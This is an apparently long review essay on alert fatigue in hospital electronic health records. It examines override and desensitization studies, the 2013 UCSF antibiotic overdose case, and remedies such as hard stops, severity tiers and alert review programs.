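Of the six reminders, only the 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed an early peak in acceptance and then a drop. Ancker and colleagues think the drop reflects the season, since patients who come in late in the winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. The team concluded that the data did not support desensitization.

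The test was small and could easily have missed a moderate decline. A reminder could qualify with as few as 50 showings over six months. Some clinicians accepted nothing for months at a time, which also prevented the team from calculating errors that allow for each clinician's own habits. If acceptance started at 20 percent and fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks, the rate in the recruitment study described below, it would be 14 percent after six months. A decline of that size would be hard to detect when monthly rates vary this much.

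These clinicians were also used to reminders. The network had used its record system since 2003, and the median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year. If clinicians had already learned over seven years to close the reminders, a seventh or eighth kind of message would start with a low response rate and stay there. The team acknowledges that participants received so many alerts that overload and desensitization may both have reached their limits before the study began. Ray and colleagues' proposal to measure fatigue from a baseline has the same problem.

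Clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of drug alerts, and the median clinician's rate rounds to zero, which left little room for a decline. The association between repeats and acceptance was about as large as for reminders, but it was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between nurse practitioners, who accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts, and physicians, who accepted 0.2 percent. This gap remained after adjustment for how sick their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology, but both explanations are speculative because the sample included only 19 nurse practitioners.

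### A recruitment alert that lost some of its effect

The evidence for desensitization is stronger for an alert with a different purpose. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts asking them to consider patients for an ongoing clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7 percent with each time period (p < 0.0001), but physicians still responded to 30 to 40 percent of the alerts after 36 weeks.

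Secondary accounts disagree on the length of a "time period". Ancker and colleagues cite the decline as 2.7 percent per week, while Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives two weeks and a starting rate of about 50 percent. Two weeks must be right, because a rate that starts at 50 percent and loses 2.7 percent of its value every two weeks reaches about 31 percent by the end of the study. A weekly loss would bring it to about 19 percent, well below both the range that Embi and Leonard report and the final rate of about 35 percent that Ancker and colleagues themselves give.

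The paper's title calls it a randomized controlled study, which makes the evidence for the decline sound stronger than it is. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive the alerts, but the decline occurred over time among those who received them, so randomization doesn't rule out other changes over the same 36 weeks as the cause.

The supply of suitable patients probably shrank. Physicians may have referred the obvious candidates early, so later alerts increasingly concerned patients who had already declined or did not qualify. *Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* (Health Data Management) reports that referrals fell faster and further than responses did. A shrinking pool of candidates would have that effect, but so would physicians who kept responding to alerts but stopped making the effort to refer anyone.

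Physicians in the recruitment study also saw surprisingly few alerts. Fierce Healthcare reports a total of 907, about five per physician, or one every seven weeks. If a message loses a third of its effect after five showings, clinicians in New York, who saw thousands of alerts a year, should have stopped responding almost at once. Either desensitization happens so quickly that it was over before most researchers started counting, or something else explains much of the recruitment study's fall in response.

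### Override rates over years

Hospital data covering longer periods mostly show override rates rising. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, describe a study by Topaz and colleagues in which the override rate for allergy alerts at two large academic medical centers rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. They also cite Lin and colleagues, who found that the rate rose from 68.6 percent of 105 allergy alerts in 2001 to 81.2 percent of 420 in 2006.

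In the Topaz data, acceptance fell from 16.7 to 12.4 percent over nine years, a relative decline of about a quarter, or a little over 3 percent a year. The response to the recruitment alert fell nearly as much every two weeks as acceptance in the Topaz data fell in a year. Teaching hospitals also replace their trainee doctors every few years, so many of the people overriding alerts in 2013 can't have been there in 2004. A slow rise in overrides across a changing staff is poor evidence that individual clinicians are tiring. Newcomers may learn from colleagues to dismiss the alerts, or the alerts may have become less accurate.

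There are good reasons to suspect the alerts. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 opioid allergy alerts from two Boston hospitals over the same ten years. The override rate reached 89.7 percent in 2013. In 38.2 percent of cases, the recorded "allergy" was a reaction that does not involve the immune system, such as an upset stomach. Wrong entries are also hard to get rid of. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin problem despite a negative skin test. Staff had recorded the allergy again, without good reason, for 20 of the 55 patients who returned to the medical center within a year. If errors like these build up in allergy lists over the years, we would expect clinicians to override more allergy alerts in the tenth year than in the first.

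A study in Seoul avoids the problem of changing staff. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors who prescribed in each of the 18 months after July 2016, when their 2,000-bed hospital had just introduced a new record system. The system's alerts appear as colored text under the prescription without interrupting the doctor's typing, and disappear if the doctor changes the order as advised. Doctors overrode 61.9 percent of 2,706,395 alerts, meaning that they left the dose or the drug unchanged.

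Overrides followed a single trend until month 12, when they turned upwards. On average, each doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger among trainees and fellows than among senior staff, and larger among doctors who received more alerts.

Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year the doctors had become familiar with the system and tired of it. Their graphs also show that the number of alerts rose after the first year, so overload is at least as good an explanation. A delay of a year does not look like desensitization as the New York team defined it, with an early peak and then a decline. The hospital received updated drug rules every month, and Cha and colleagues concede that a rule change could have affected the result. They did not judge whether overrides were appropriate, so doctors may have learned which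 of the new system's alerts to disregard.

Clinicians do report learning of that kind. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) grouped 67 hospital studies by how long the software had been in use. In studies from the second to the fifth year, clinicians often described weighing the software's advice against their own judgment and rejecting it when the two conflicted. In the first months, they more often complained of poor explanations and lost time. But the studies covered different systems in different hospitals, and about half the evidence came from the first six months. The review also excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers that lacked information on how long after launch the data were collected. Hardly any team had gone back to the same system to see how acceptance changed.

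### Dismissal as a habit

The overload and desensitization explanations both assume that a clinician registers an alert before deciding how much attention to give it. Baysari and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, doubt that this happens when there are too many alerts. They propose that overriding becomes a habit that a cue in the clinician's surroundings triggers automatically, with little conscious intention. The cue might be the alert window opening at a familiar point in the order.

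Clinicians may close alerts out of habit, which strengthens with repetition, rather than through desensitization, in which their response to alerts weakens. If so, they should dismiss a new alert from its first day when it appears in the same window as the old ones. Its acceptance rate would start low and not decline, which is roughly what happened with most of the new reminders in New York. These steady rates are evidence against desensitization and are consistent with habit, but they don't confirm it. Clinicians who read every new reminder and found it no more useful than the others would produce the same pattern.

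Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Several described recognizing an alert by its title, color or layout and closing it without reading the rest. One recalled reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards knowing only that it was "not relevant to me". Some had broken the habit after a mistake or a change of job, but it came back. One of these doctors said that the brain becomes complacent again when nothing bad happens for a long time.

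The doctors did not always regard this as fatigue. Many thought they could recognize familiar alerts quickly and correctly, and found ambiguous alerts more tiring. They complained about repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving at once, and rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. This is close to the pattern in New York. Unlike the New York records, the interviews pointed strongly to time pressure. Doctors who normally paid attention to alerts said they clicked through them on ward rounds and when tasks had piled up.

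Some had learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues do it. This could explain why the override rate at a teaching hospital stays high even as the staff changes.

Twenty volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is, and people are poor at reporting what they do without thinking. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) surveyed a larger group. In that survey, 55 percent of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them, and 76 percent said they found alerts helpful.

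Some experimental evidence also comes from a 2010 simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues describe. Clinicians worked through a test system under time pressure and sometimes handled an alert wrongly because they acted automatically. The size of the effect is unclear because Ancker and colleagues give it as both 8 of 211 alerts and 13 percent, and 8 of 211 is under 4 percent.

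### Crying wolf

Hospitals fear that false alarms will make people respond to true ones more slowly or not at all. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the cry-wolf effect. One proposed mechanism is probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it has proved correct. Someone who learned that one alert in twenty is correct would then act on about one in twenty. If they also did not read the alerts, the ones they acted on would be correct no more often than the rest, as with clinician B in the earlier example.

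People respond less to a source that is often wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots perform a task resembling flight control while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the researchers made the display more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the flying task. People may also respond less to a source that sends too many messages. Baseman and colleagues ran a randomized trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds that a recipient remembered the content of a message fell by 41 percent. But the researchers randomized the delivery method, not the number of messages, so this finding is an association, like those in New York. Remembering a message also differs from acting on a warning.

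Compliance with alerts can fall without a cry-wolf effect. Pilots who ignore more false alerts but still respond to the true ones, for example, have become better at their job. To tell the difference, researchers have to establish which alerts or responses were correct, and most of the studies in this section did not.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Did they separate right responses from wrong ones? |
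|---|---|---|
| Ancker and colleagues | Reminders and drug alerts accepted | No |
| Embi and Leonard | Responses to a recruitment alert, and referrals | No |
| Topaz and colleagues | Allergy alerts overridden | No |
| Cha and colleagues | Prescriptions left unchanged after an alert | No |
| van der Sijs and colleagues, 2010 simulation | Alerts handled wrongly | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues, 2011 | Overrides that experts judged inappropriate | Yes |
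| Wickens and colleagues, air traffic control | Responses to true and false alerts | Yes |

Miller and colleagues come closest to the question in a hospital setting. They studied interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner that reacts with many other drugs, and had experts review the charts to identify wrong overrides. According to Ancker and colleagues' summary, the only factor associated with wrong overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. This result would be expected if alert overload caused the errors, but it is only an association. Patients who set off many alerts at once also tend to have more complicated treatment, which makes mistakes more likely anyway.

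*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no cry-wolf effect. The study examined 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were about to come too close to each other. It used radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long the response took. Of the alerts, 47 percent were false. Among the five facilities, controllers at those with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not come too close more often.

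In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that an even higher share of these conflict alerts, 62 percent, were a nuisance. They based their estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it is harder to use to test whether controllers ignored alerts they needed. Wickens and colleagues used radar tracks to measure the danger independently of what the controller did. Hospital researchers rarely have a comparable measure and must rely on a reviewer's reading of the chart.

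Controllers also have an advantage that prescribers often lack, because they are already watching the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers had often acted before the alert appeared. The alert confirmed something they knew, so a high rate of false alerts did little harm. A doctor who has forgotten a patient's kidney disease is not watching for the danger, and the alert may be the only prompt. The journal version of the study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, accepts that false alarms cause cry-wolf behavior in health care. False alerts were also much rarer in the control rooms than in many hospitals. In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, the share of irrelevant alerts in the sample was almost twice the controllers' rate of false ones.

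## San Francisco, 2013: a correct overdose warning that was dismissed

On July 26, 2013, a 16-year-old boy with NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, entered a children's hospital in San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of the one tablet he was supposed to get. The hospital's software had warned the doctor who ordered the drug and the pharmacist who approved the order, but each had closed the warning.

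The hospital is part of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which acknowledges the error on its website. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) is an interview with the head of its hospital medicine division, who centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the overdose. Wachter spoke to the clinicians involved about why they carried on, information that audits of overrides lack. However, the clinicians gave their reasons after the overdose, to a writer with an argument to make about hospital computers. Retellings of his talks also don't always match the book. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) gives the boy's age as 12, while *The Error*, a chapter of the book, gives 16.

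### How one tablet became 38½

Doctors often calculate a child's dose from body weight, so the order screen accepted doses in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram. According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), a resident (a doctor in specialist training) first entered the order in milligrams per kilogram. The pharmacist told her to change it so that the boy would receive 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the dose field had kept the unit from the previous entry, so she ordered 160 milligrams for every kilogram of the boy's weight.

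The boy weighed about 85 pounds, or 38.5 kilograms, according to the chapter *The Patient*, so the order for 160 milligrams per kilogram came to about 6,160 milligrams. The correct entry was a little over 4 milligrams per kilogram. Because each tablet contained 160 milligrams, the number of tablets equaled the boy's weight in kilograms, and the same mistake with a 70-kilogram adult would have produced an order for 70 tablets. Anyone who noticed the unit would have seen that 160 was absurd, but the resident and the pharmacist both had that number in mind.

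Wachter partly blames the display. In Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015), he argues that the unit in use should be as obvious as whether a keyboard's caps lock is on.

### Two warnings, both closed

According to Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, the first warning, that the dose was an overdose, went to the resident, who clicked out of it. The chapter *The Doctor* says she had completed ten hours of training on Epic's record system and had used it in medical school. She found the alerts a constant nuisance. Even an order for Tylenol (acetaminophen) every four hours for a feverish child triggered one. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) adds that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

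Nothing set the warning apart from these. Seegert, reporting a talk by Wachter, writes that the software could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. By that account, a dose slightly over the limit produced the same sort of message as a dose 39 times too high. The resident may also have had reason to discount the warning because a pharmacist had just told her what the dose should be. Either habit or overload could explain her click, and the two explanations could not be separated using the New York data. Advice from colleagues is a third possible influence, which some of the Australian junior doctors also described.

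The order then went to the pediatric pharmacist, who, according to the chapter *The Pharmacist*, had to approve every medication order on the children's service before it reached the nurse. He also received a warning and clicked out of it. He had asked for 160, and the order showed 160. Seegert describes the staff as seeing "what they expected to see", because the number was right and only the unit was wrong. The pharmacist's approval was a weaker check than it might appear, since he was approving a correction he had requested.

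Wachter says the hospital's computer system produced 30,000 alerts a month for doctors and 160,000 for pharmacists. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, he puts the doctors' figure at 30,000 to 40,000. Even at the lower figure, the doctors together received about 1,000 alerts a day, and the pharmacists more than 5,000. In a typical month, the two warnings about this order would have been among some 190,000 alerts.

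These totals show a heavy load, especially on the pharmacists, but Wachter gives no override rate to compare with those from Boston or Seoul. He says only that the vast majority of the alerts were false alarms. He often adds a third figure, 2.5 million a month, which counts alarms from intensive care monitors rather than alerts on medication orders.

### The robot, the bar code and the nurse

After the pharmacist approved the order, no machine checked the dose itself again. The order went to a dispensing robot, part of an automated pharmacy that the hospital had recently phased in. UCSF (2011) reported that the new system had prepared 350,000 doses during the phase-in without an error. That record presumably measures whether each package matched its order, so a package of 38½ correctly picked tablets would count as error-free. Wachter points out that before the robot, a pharmacy technician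 would have had to pour out 39 pills for a single dose and might have stopped to ask why.

The nurse thought the number was strange. According to the chapter *The Nurse*, she had been at UCSF for about ten months, in her first job after nursing school. Salber reports that she was filling in on a ward she did not know. In Wachter's reconstruction for Radio Health Journal, she knew the order had to get past a doctor, a pharmacist, the robot and the alerts before it reached her, so she decided it was probably right.

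She then scanned the bar code on each packet, and the scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. Wachter describes the bar code's job at that stage as defending the order. Scanning checks that the nurse has the drug and amount ordered, and it would have stopped her if she had picked up the wrong drug, but it doesn't check whether the order makes sense. In this case it probably did harm by confirming a number that the nurse had doubted.

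She unwrapped the pills into a cup and they filled half of it, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She later told Wachter that she had thought he was a good kid for taking them all. The boy might have objected, since Seegert calls the drug one of his standard medications, but Salber reports that his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

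In some retellings, the nurse also dismissed a warning. *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) describes the software flagging the excessive dose at every point and a person keeping it every time. Seegert lists the nurse among those who ignored alerts, yet also writes that the system told her to proceed. Wachter has said consistently in several interviews that there were two warnings, after which machines confirmed the order. If he is right, the nurse did not override any warning, and alert fatigue cannot explain her part in the error.

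The staff discovered the overdose only when the boy complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. Hours after taking the pills he had a grand mal (whole-body) seizure and stopped breathing. He spent a week in intensive care and recovered.

### Checks that rely on earlier checks

Wachter uses safety researchers' Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an error reaches the patient only when the holes line up. He says hospitals expected technology to plug some of the holes, but it is making new ones.

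In the Swiss cheese model, layers of checks give strong protection only if they are independent. If a hospital has three checks that each miss one overdose in ten, one in a thousand gets through when the three people judge separately. If the second and third people approve whatever the first has approved, one in ten gets through. The checks at UCSF were closer to the second arrangement. The pharmacist was reading a number he had supplied, the robot and the scanner worked from the order he had approved, and the nurse set aside her own doubt because the order had passed the other checks.

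Her reasoning made some sense. A teaching hospital treats many patients with unusual diseases, and most strange orders that a doctor and a pharmacist have both approved are presumably strange for good reason. But she assumed the order had passed the alert checks, when it had triggered a warning for both the doctor and the pharmacist, and each had closed it. She then took the order's arrival as evidence that it was safe.

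A note on the order saying that two people had overridden an overdose warning might have prompted the nurse to call and question the dose. It might also have achieved little, because if pharmacists were dismissing thousands of alerts a day, many harmless orders would carry the same note and nurses would soon learn to ignore it.

The resident and the pharmacist dismissed the software's warnings, while the nurse trusted its order too much. *The Nurse* opens with a definition of automation bias, which fits her mistake better than theirs, since following the software's advice at either of the first two steps would have caught the error. If the resident or the pharmacist had acted on the warning, the nurse's confidence in the earlier checks would have been justified.

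### What one case cannot settle

The case shows that clinicians can dismiss a correct and urgent warning that arrives among many trivial ones, but not how often they do. Wachter wrote about this order because it ended in a seizure. If the resident had read the warning and corrected the unit, the order would probably not have drawn his attention. If even 1 percent of UCSF's 190,000 monthly alerts were correct, the staff would have received 1,900 correct warnings a month, and they may have followed nearly all of them or very few.

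Such errors are also inherently hard to count. In an interview with PSNet, Wachter cites a study in which Gordon Schiff's group examined about 100,000 reported medication errors. The reports attributed 6 percent of them to technology. Wachter thinks this figure is probably too low, because when somebody ignores an alert on a day with 57 others, the person classifying the error may not blame the technology. That is plausible, but the true share is unknown. According to PSNet's article on alert fatigue, few studies quantify the harm.

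Some evidence suggests that the UCSF overdose was not an isolated event. PSNet summarizes a study in which investigators reviewed all antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. Those prescriptions were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. The investigators used the results to remove some useless alerts.

It is less clear than most retellings suggest that fewer alerts would have prevented the overdose. PSNet attributes it "in large part" to the advice to ignore alerts, and Wachter attributes it to the cry-wolf effect. But the resident and the pharmacist both believed that 160 was correct, because one had told the other so. They could well have dismissed even a rare warning, assuming the software was wrong.

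Wachter proposes reviewing the alerts one by one and removing any that people always dismiss. If staff were closing practically every overdose alert, this rule would have removed the correct warning in this case, unless the hospital had first separated doses slightly over the limit from doses many times over it.

Several other changes could have prevented the overdose without changing the number of alerts. The dose field could have returned to milligrams after each entry, or displayed the number of tablets in large type. A technician could have counted the pills, or a nurse who knew the ward could have been on duty. Because any one of these changes might have prevented the harm, the case cannot show which would prevent the most harm elsewhere. Wachter told Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that hospitals used to analyze dramatic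 errors one at a time, and that he considers the later move towards measuring harm systematically a healthy one.

The case does not justify going back to paper orders. Seegert reports Wachter's view that a handwritten order would have prevented this particular error, because it would have given the drug, the number of pills and the frequency. Yet Wachter says he would not go to a hospital without computerized ordering, because illegible handwriting led to wrong doses that killed many people.

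### What the hospital changed

Seegert reports, without giving details, that the hospital had changed its record system and internal procedures by March 2015. Wachter recommends a "stop the line" culture, in which anybody who suspects a mistake can halt the work without being penalized. This would help someone like the nurse, who had doubts, but it would not have helped the resident or the pharmacist, who had none. A hard stop on extreme doses, one of the remedies in the next section, would not have depended on anybody suspecting a mistake.

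Medication errors remained a concern at UCSF's children's hospitals. *Medication Error Reduction*, an internal funding proposal by Willoughby and Nguyen, reports that medication and fluid errors are the largest group of events in the hospitals' incident reporting system. It describes a task force that would assess the data on harm. A high count can mean that many errors happen or that staff readily report them, and Wachter's recommendation, if it worked, would raise the number of reports.

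## Three remedies: blocking the order, ranking warnings, removing them

The software in San Francisco warned two people about the 38½ tablets and then accepted the order. A hard stop would have blocked it. Hospitals have also tried removing warnings that rarely help and ranking the rest. Ranking makes a warning about a dose 39 times too high look different from one about a dose slightly over the limit. All of these remedies can lower an override rate without making clinicians better at recognizing a correct warning. The important measures are whether clinicians then follow more of the correct warnings and whether fewer patients are harmed.

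### Blocking an order in Philadelphia

Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial of blocking that involved trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (brand name Septra), the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. The drug makes bleeding much more likely in patients who also take the blood thinner warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

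The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. For one group, the software blocked any order that would put a patient on both drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get around the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The team therefore called the alert a "nearly" hard stop. The other group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a phone call from a pharmacist after the order, so the trial did not compare a block with an ordinary pop-up that the clinician can close.

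Strom's team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 percent). HealthExec mistakenly gives 13.5 percent as the control group's share of undesired responses, which contradicts its own count of 128.

The fourfold difference may overstate the effect, because the ten-minute limit favors the block. If a pharmacist phoned a control-group doctor after 15 minutes and the doctor then cancelled the warfarin, the response would have counted as undesired. Clinicians in the blocked group still reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of their 194 alerts.

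The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical. After six months, the board stopped the trial because four patients in the blocked group had received their treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days, and that Strom thought the prescribers had probably been distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacy. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

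David Bates, whose group carried out the Boston audits, wrote an editorial to accompany the trial. He was most concerned about the delayed antibiotic, because it is the best drug for some serious infections and he thought the delay put these patients at greater risk than the interaction did.

If clinicians in the blocked group had responded like the control group, they would have dropped the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts. They dropped it after 111, or 85 more, with four known delays. That is roughly one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the block was worth the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not measure. Some of the 85 may also have needed both drugs. Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The four delayed patients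 presumably counted as desired responses in the trial, since their prescribers did not reorder in time.

A block raises acceptance of correct and incorrect alerts together, so it cannot improve discrimination as described for clinicians A and B. Blocks make most sense where almost every alert is correct, or where a clinician with a good reason can get an exception quickly. An order for 39 tablets of an antibiotic in a single dose meets the first condition, since hardly any patient could need it. Strom's example was isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. The warfarin combination meets neither condition, and the hospitals went back to having pharmacists phone prescribers.

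### Later reviews of hard stops

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarizes a 2018 review of 32 articles on hard stops by Powers and colleagues at Yale. Of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care, 11 found an improvement, and half of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer drug hypersensitivity reactions.

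These figures are encouraging, but most of the studies cannot show that blocking caused the improvement. Only four compared a hard stop with a soft stop, which the clinician can pass after giving a reason. Three favored the hard stop. The fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found that both kinds of alert improved ordering and neither did better. No study compared adverse events between the two, so nobody knew how many patients a block harms for each one it protects, the question the Philadelphia trial had raised eight years earlier.

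Of ten studies that reported how users felt about the alerts, three found that clinicians accepted them poorly and looked for ways around them. In one, a hospital required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, but they avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, doctors clicked the fastest way through a mandatory pain assessment even when this left contradictory entries in the record.

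False entries may do more damage than overrides. A made-up value entered to get past one alert can trigger another alert wrongly or keep a correct one from appearing. When a doctor dismisses a soft alert, the data stay the same.

The studies with better acceptance attributed it to involving users in the design and revising the alert quickly after complaints. One attributed it to how rarely its hard stops appeared. If so, hard stops would have to be limited to a short list of orders, as Strom also recommended.

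### Ranking warnings by severity

In a tiered system, the software sorts alerts by how dangerous the problem is and shows each level differently. It might open a red window for a life-threatening drug combination and put a line of text beside a minor one. The traffic-light display of AI advice at Penda Health, described in a later section, works on the same principle. A clinician who has learned to ignore minor alerts could still notice the serious ones.

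The main evidence for sorting alerts into tiers by severity comes from *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). The study compared two hospitals whose ordering software checked for drug interactions, only one of which used tiers. According to a summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians at that hospital accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts, compared with 34 percent at the other.

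The 66-point gap is large, but the study compared only two hospitals and did not assign the tiers at random. The hospitals could have differed in their patients, staff, training or other software, and logging more alerts would not rule that out. Some of the same researchers worked on the Boston audits, so the study is not independent confirmation.

The figure of 100 percent also needs explaining, because people who are free to refuse advice hardly ever accept all of it, and even the best advice will be wrong for an occasional patient. A hospital would record exactly 100 percent if its top tier blocked the order. The comparison would then show that a hard stop works, but little about whether ranking helps clinicians notice the most important warnings.

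Other studies found that ranking alerts had much less effect. Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than moderate or low ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of the 38,409 alerts the software labeled "very severe" between 2019 and 2021.

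One pair of anticoagulants, a tablet and an injection, accounted for 49.8 percent of those alerts, or about 19,000. The researchers traced false alerts partly to software that looked for interactions over too long a period, which suggests that many came from patients switching between the two drugs, as in the Boston intensive care units. The label is correct for the combination, since giving both in full doses at once would be dangerous, but it did not fit many of the patients.

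Pharmacists at this hospital reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of those. If their judgment is sound, nearly all of these overrides were acceptable. A severity label describes how bad the harm would be, but clinicians also need to know how likely it is for this patient. A system that ranks warnings by severity alone will put many false alarms in its top tier.

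*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no consensus on how many warning levels there should be or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration used two, "critical" and "significant", while other researchers proposed five. The companies that supply interaction databases rarely know the patient's circumstances, so they rate a generic case. One expert on the paper's panel thought the rating should also depend on the alternatives, because doctors should accept less risk from a drug they could easily replace.

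### Sending the warning to someone else

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on how the design of medication alerts affects acceptance. Ranking alerts in tiers, adding shortcut buttons for common corrections, and requiring a reason for an override did not appear to raise acceptance. The only change that did was sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber.

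Their comparison covered 22 systems. Prescribers accepted 38.7 percent of the advice from the 15 systems that interrupted them with a pop-up window, and 61.6 percent from the seven that did not (p = 0.026). Four of those seven sent alerts to pharmacists, two sent advice to doctors by fax or mail, and one checked prescriptions only when the doctor asked. Four pharmacist systems are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some of them dealt with antibiotics or doses adjusted for kidney function, where doctors may already be used to consulting a pharmacist.

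Hussain and colleagues suggest that people take advice better from a polite colleague than from an alert in red capitals, and that pharmacists pass on only what is relevant. The second explanation could account for the whole difference in acceptance. If a pharmacist discards most of the false alerts, the advice that reaches the doctor has a higher positive predictive value, and the doctor would accept more of it without judging any differently. At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, prescribers accepted 79.2 percent of the pharmacists' recommendations but followed only about one in eight of the original alerts.

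But pharmacists still have to read the alerts they discard. UCSF's pharmacists already received about five times as many alerts as its doctors, and one pharmacist closed a warning about the overdose. Sending alerts to pharmacists protects patients only if the pharmacists have time to judge them.

The acceptance rate also depends on how acceptance is counted, as the Heidelberg data suggested. Three studies in Hussain and colleagues' review counted acceptance both by clicks and by later changes to the prescription.

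| Study | Accepted, by clicks | Accepted, by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues, 2012 | 18% | 47% |

The second method roughly doubles the rate, a change as large as the effect of most remedies. Adding a shortcut button can also raise the click-based acceptance rate without changing what the patient is prescribed. For example, a doctor who used to close the window and lower the dose by hand now clicks "reduce the dose" instead.

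Prescribers who give a reason for overriding a warning may not follow through on it. Hussain and colleagues report that Slight's team checked on prescribers who had promised to monitor the patient and found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of cases.

### Removing alerts by hand

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked the people who received the alerts to review them. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe the program, called Clickbusters, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022). The hospital listed its alerts, taught volunteers a ten-step method for reviewing them, and ran two three-month rounds. The team then described the changes and analyzed how often the alerts fired.

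VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) reports that the hospital eliminated some alerts, changed when others appeared or who saw them, and left alone those that reviewers found to be working well. Volunteers recommended changes, and the program's sponsors either decided whether to make them or passed them to the committee responsible for that area of care. Volunteers earned points and could win prizes based on their overall impact on the system.

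Wachter's rule of removing whatever people always dismiss would discard some useful warnings. This method avoids that mistake because a reviewer who reads the alert's criteria can ask why people dismiss it. If the alert fires for patients who have already had the recommended test, the reviewer can exclude them and keep the warning for everyone else. If the warning is right but staff close it by habit, the reviewer can keep it or send it to someone else.

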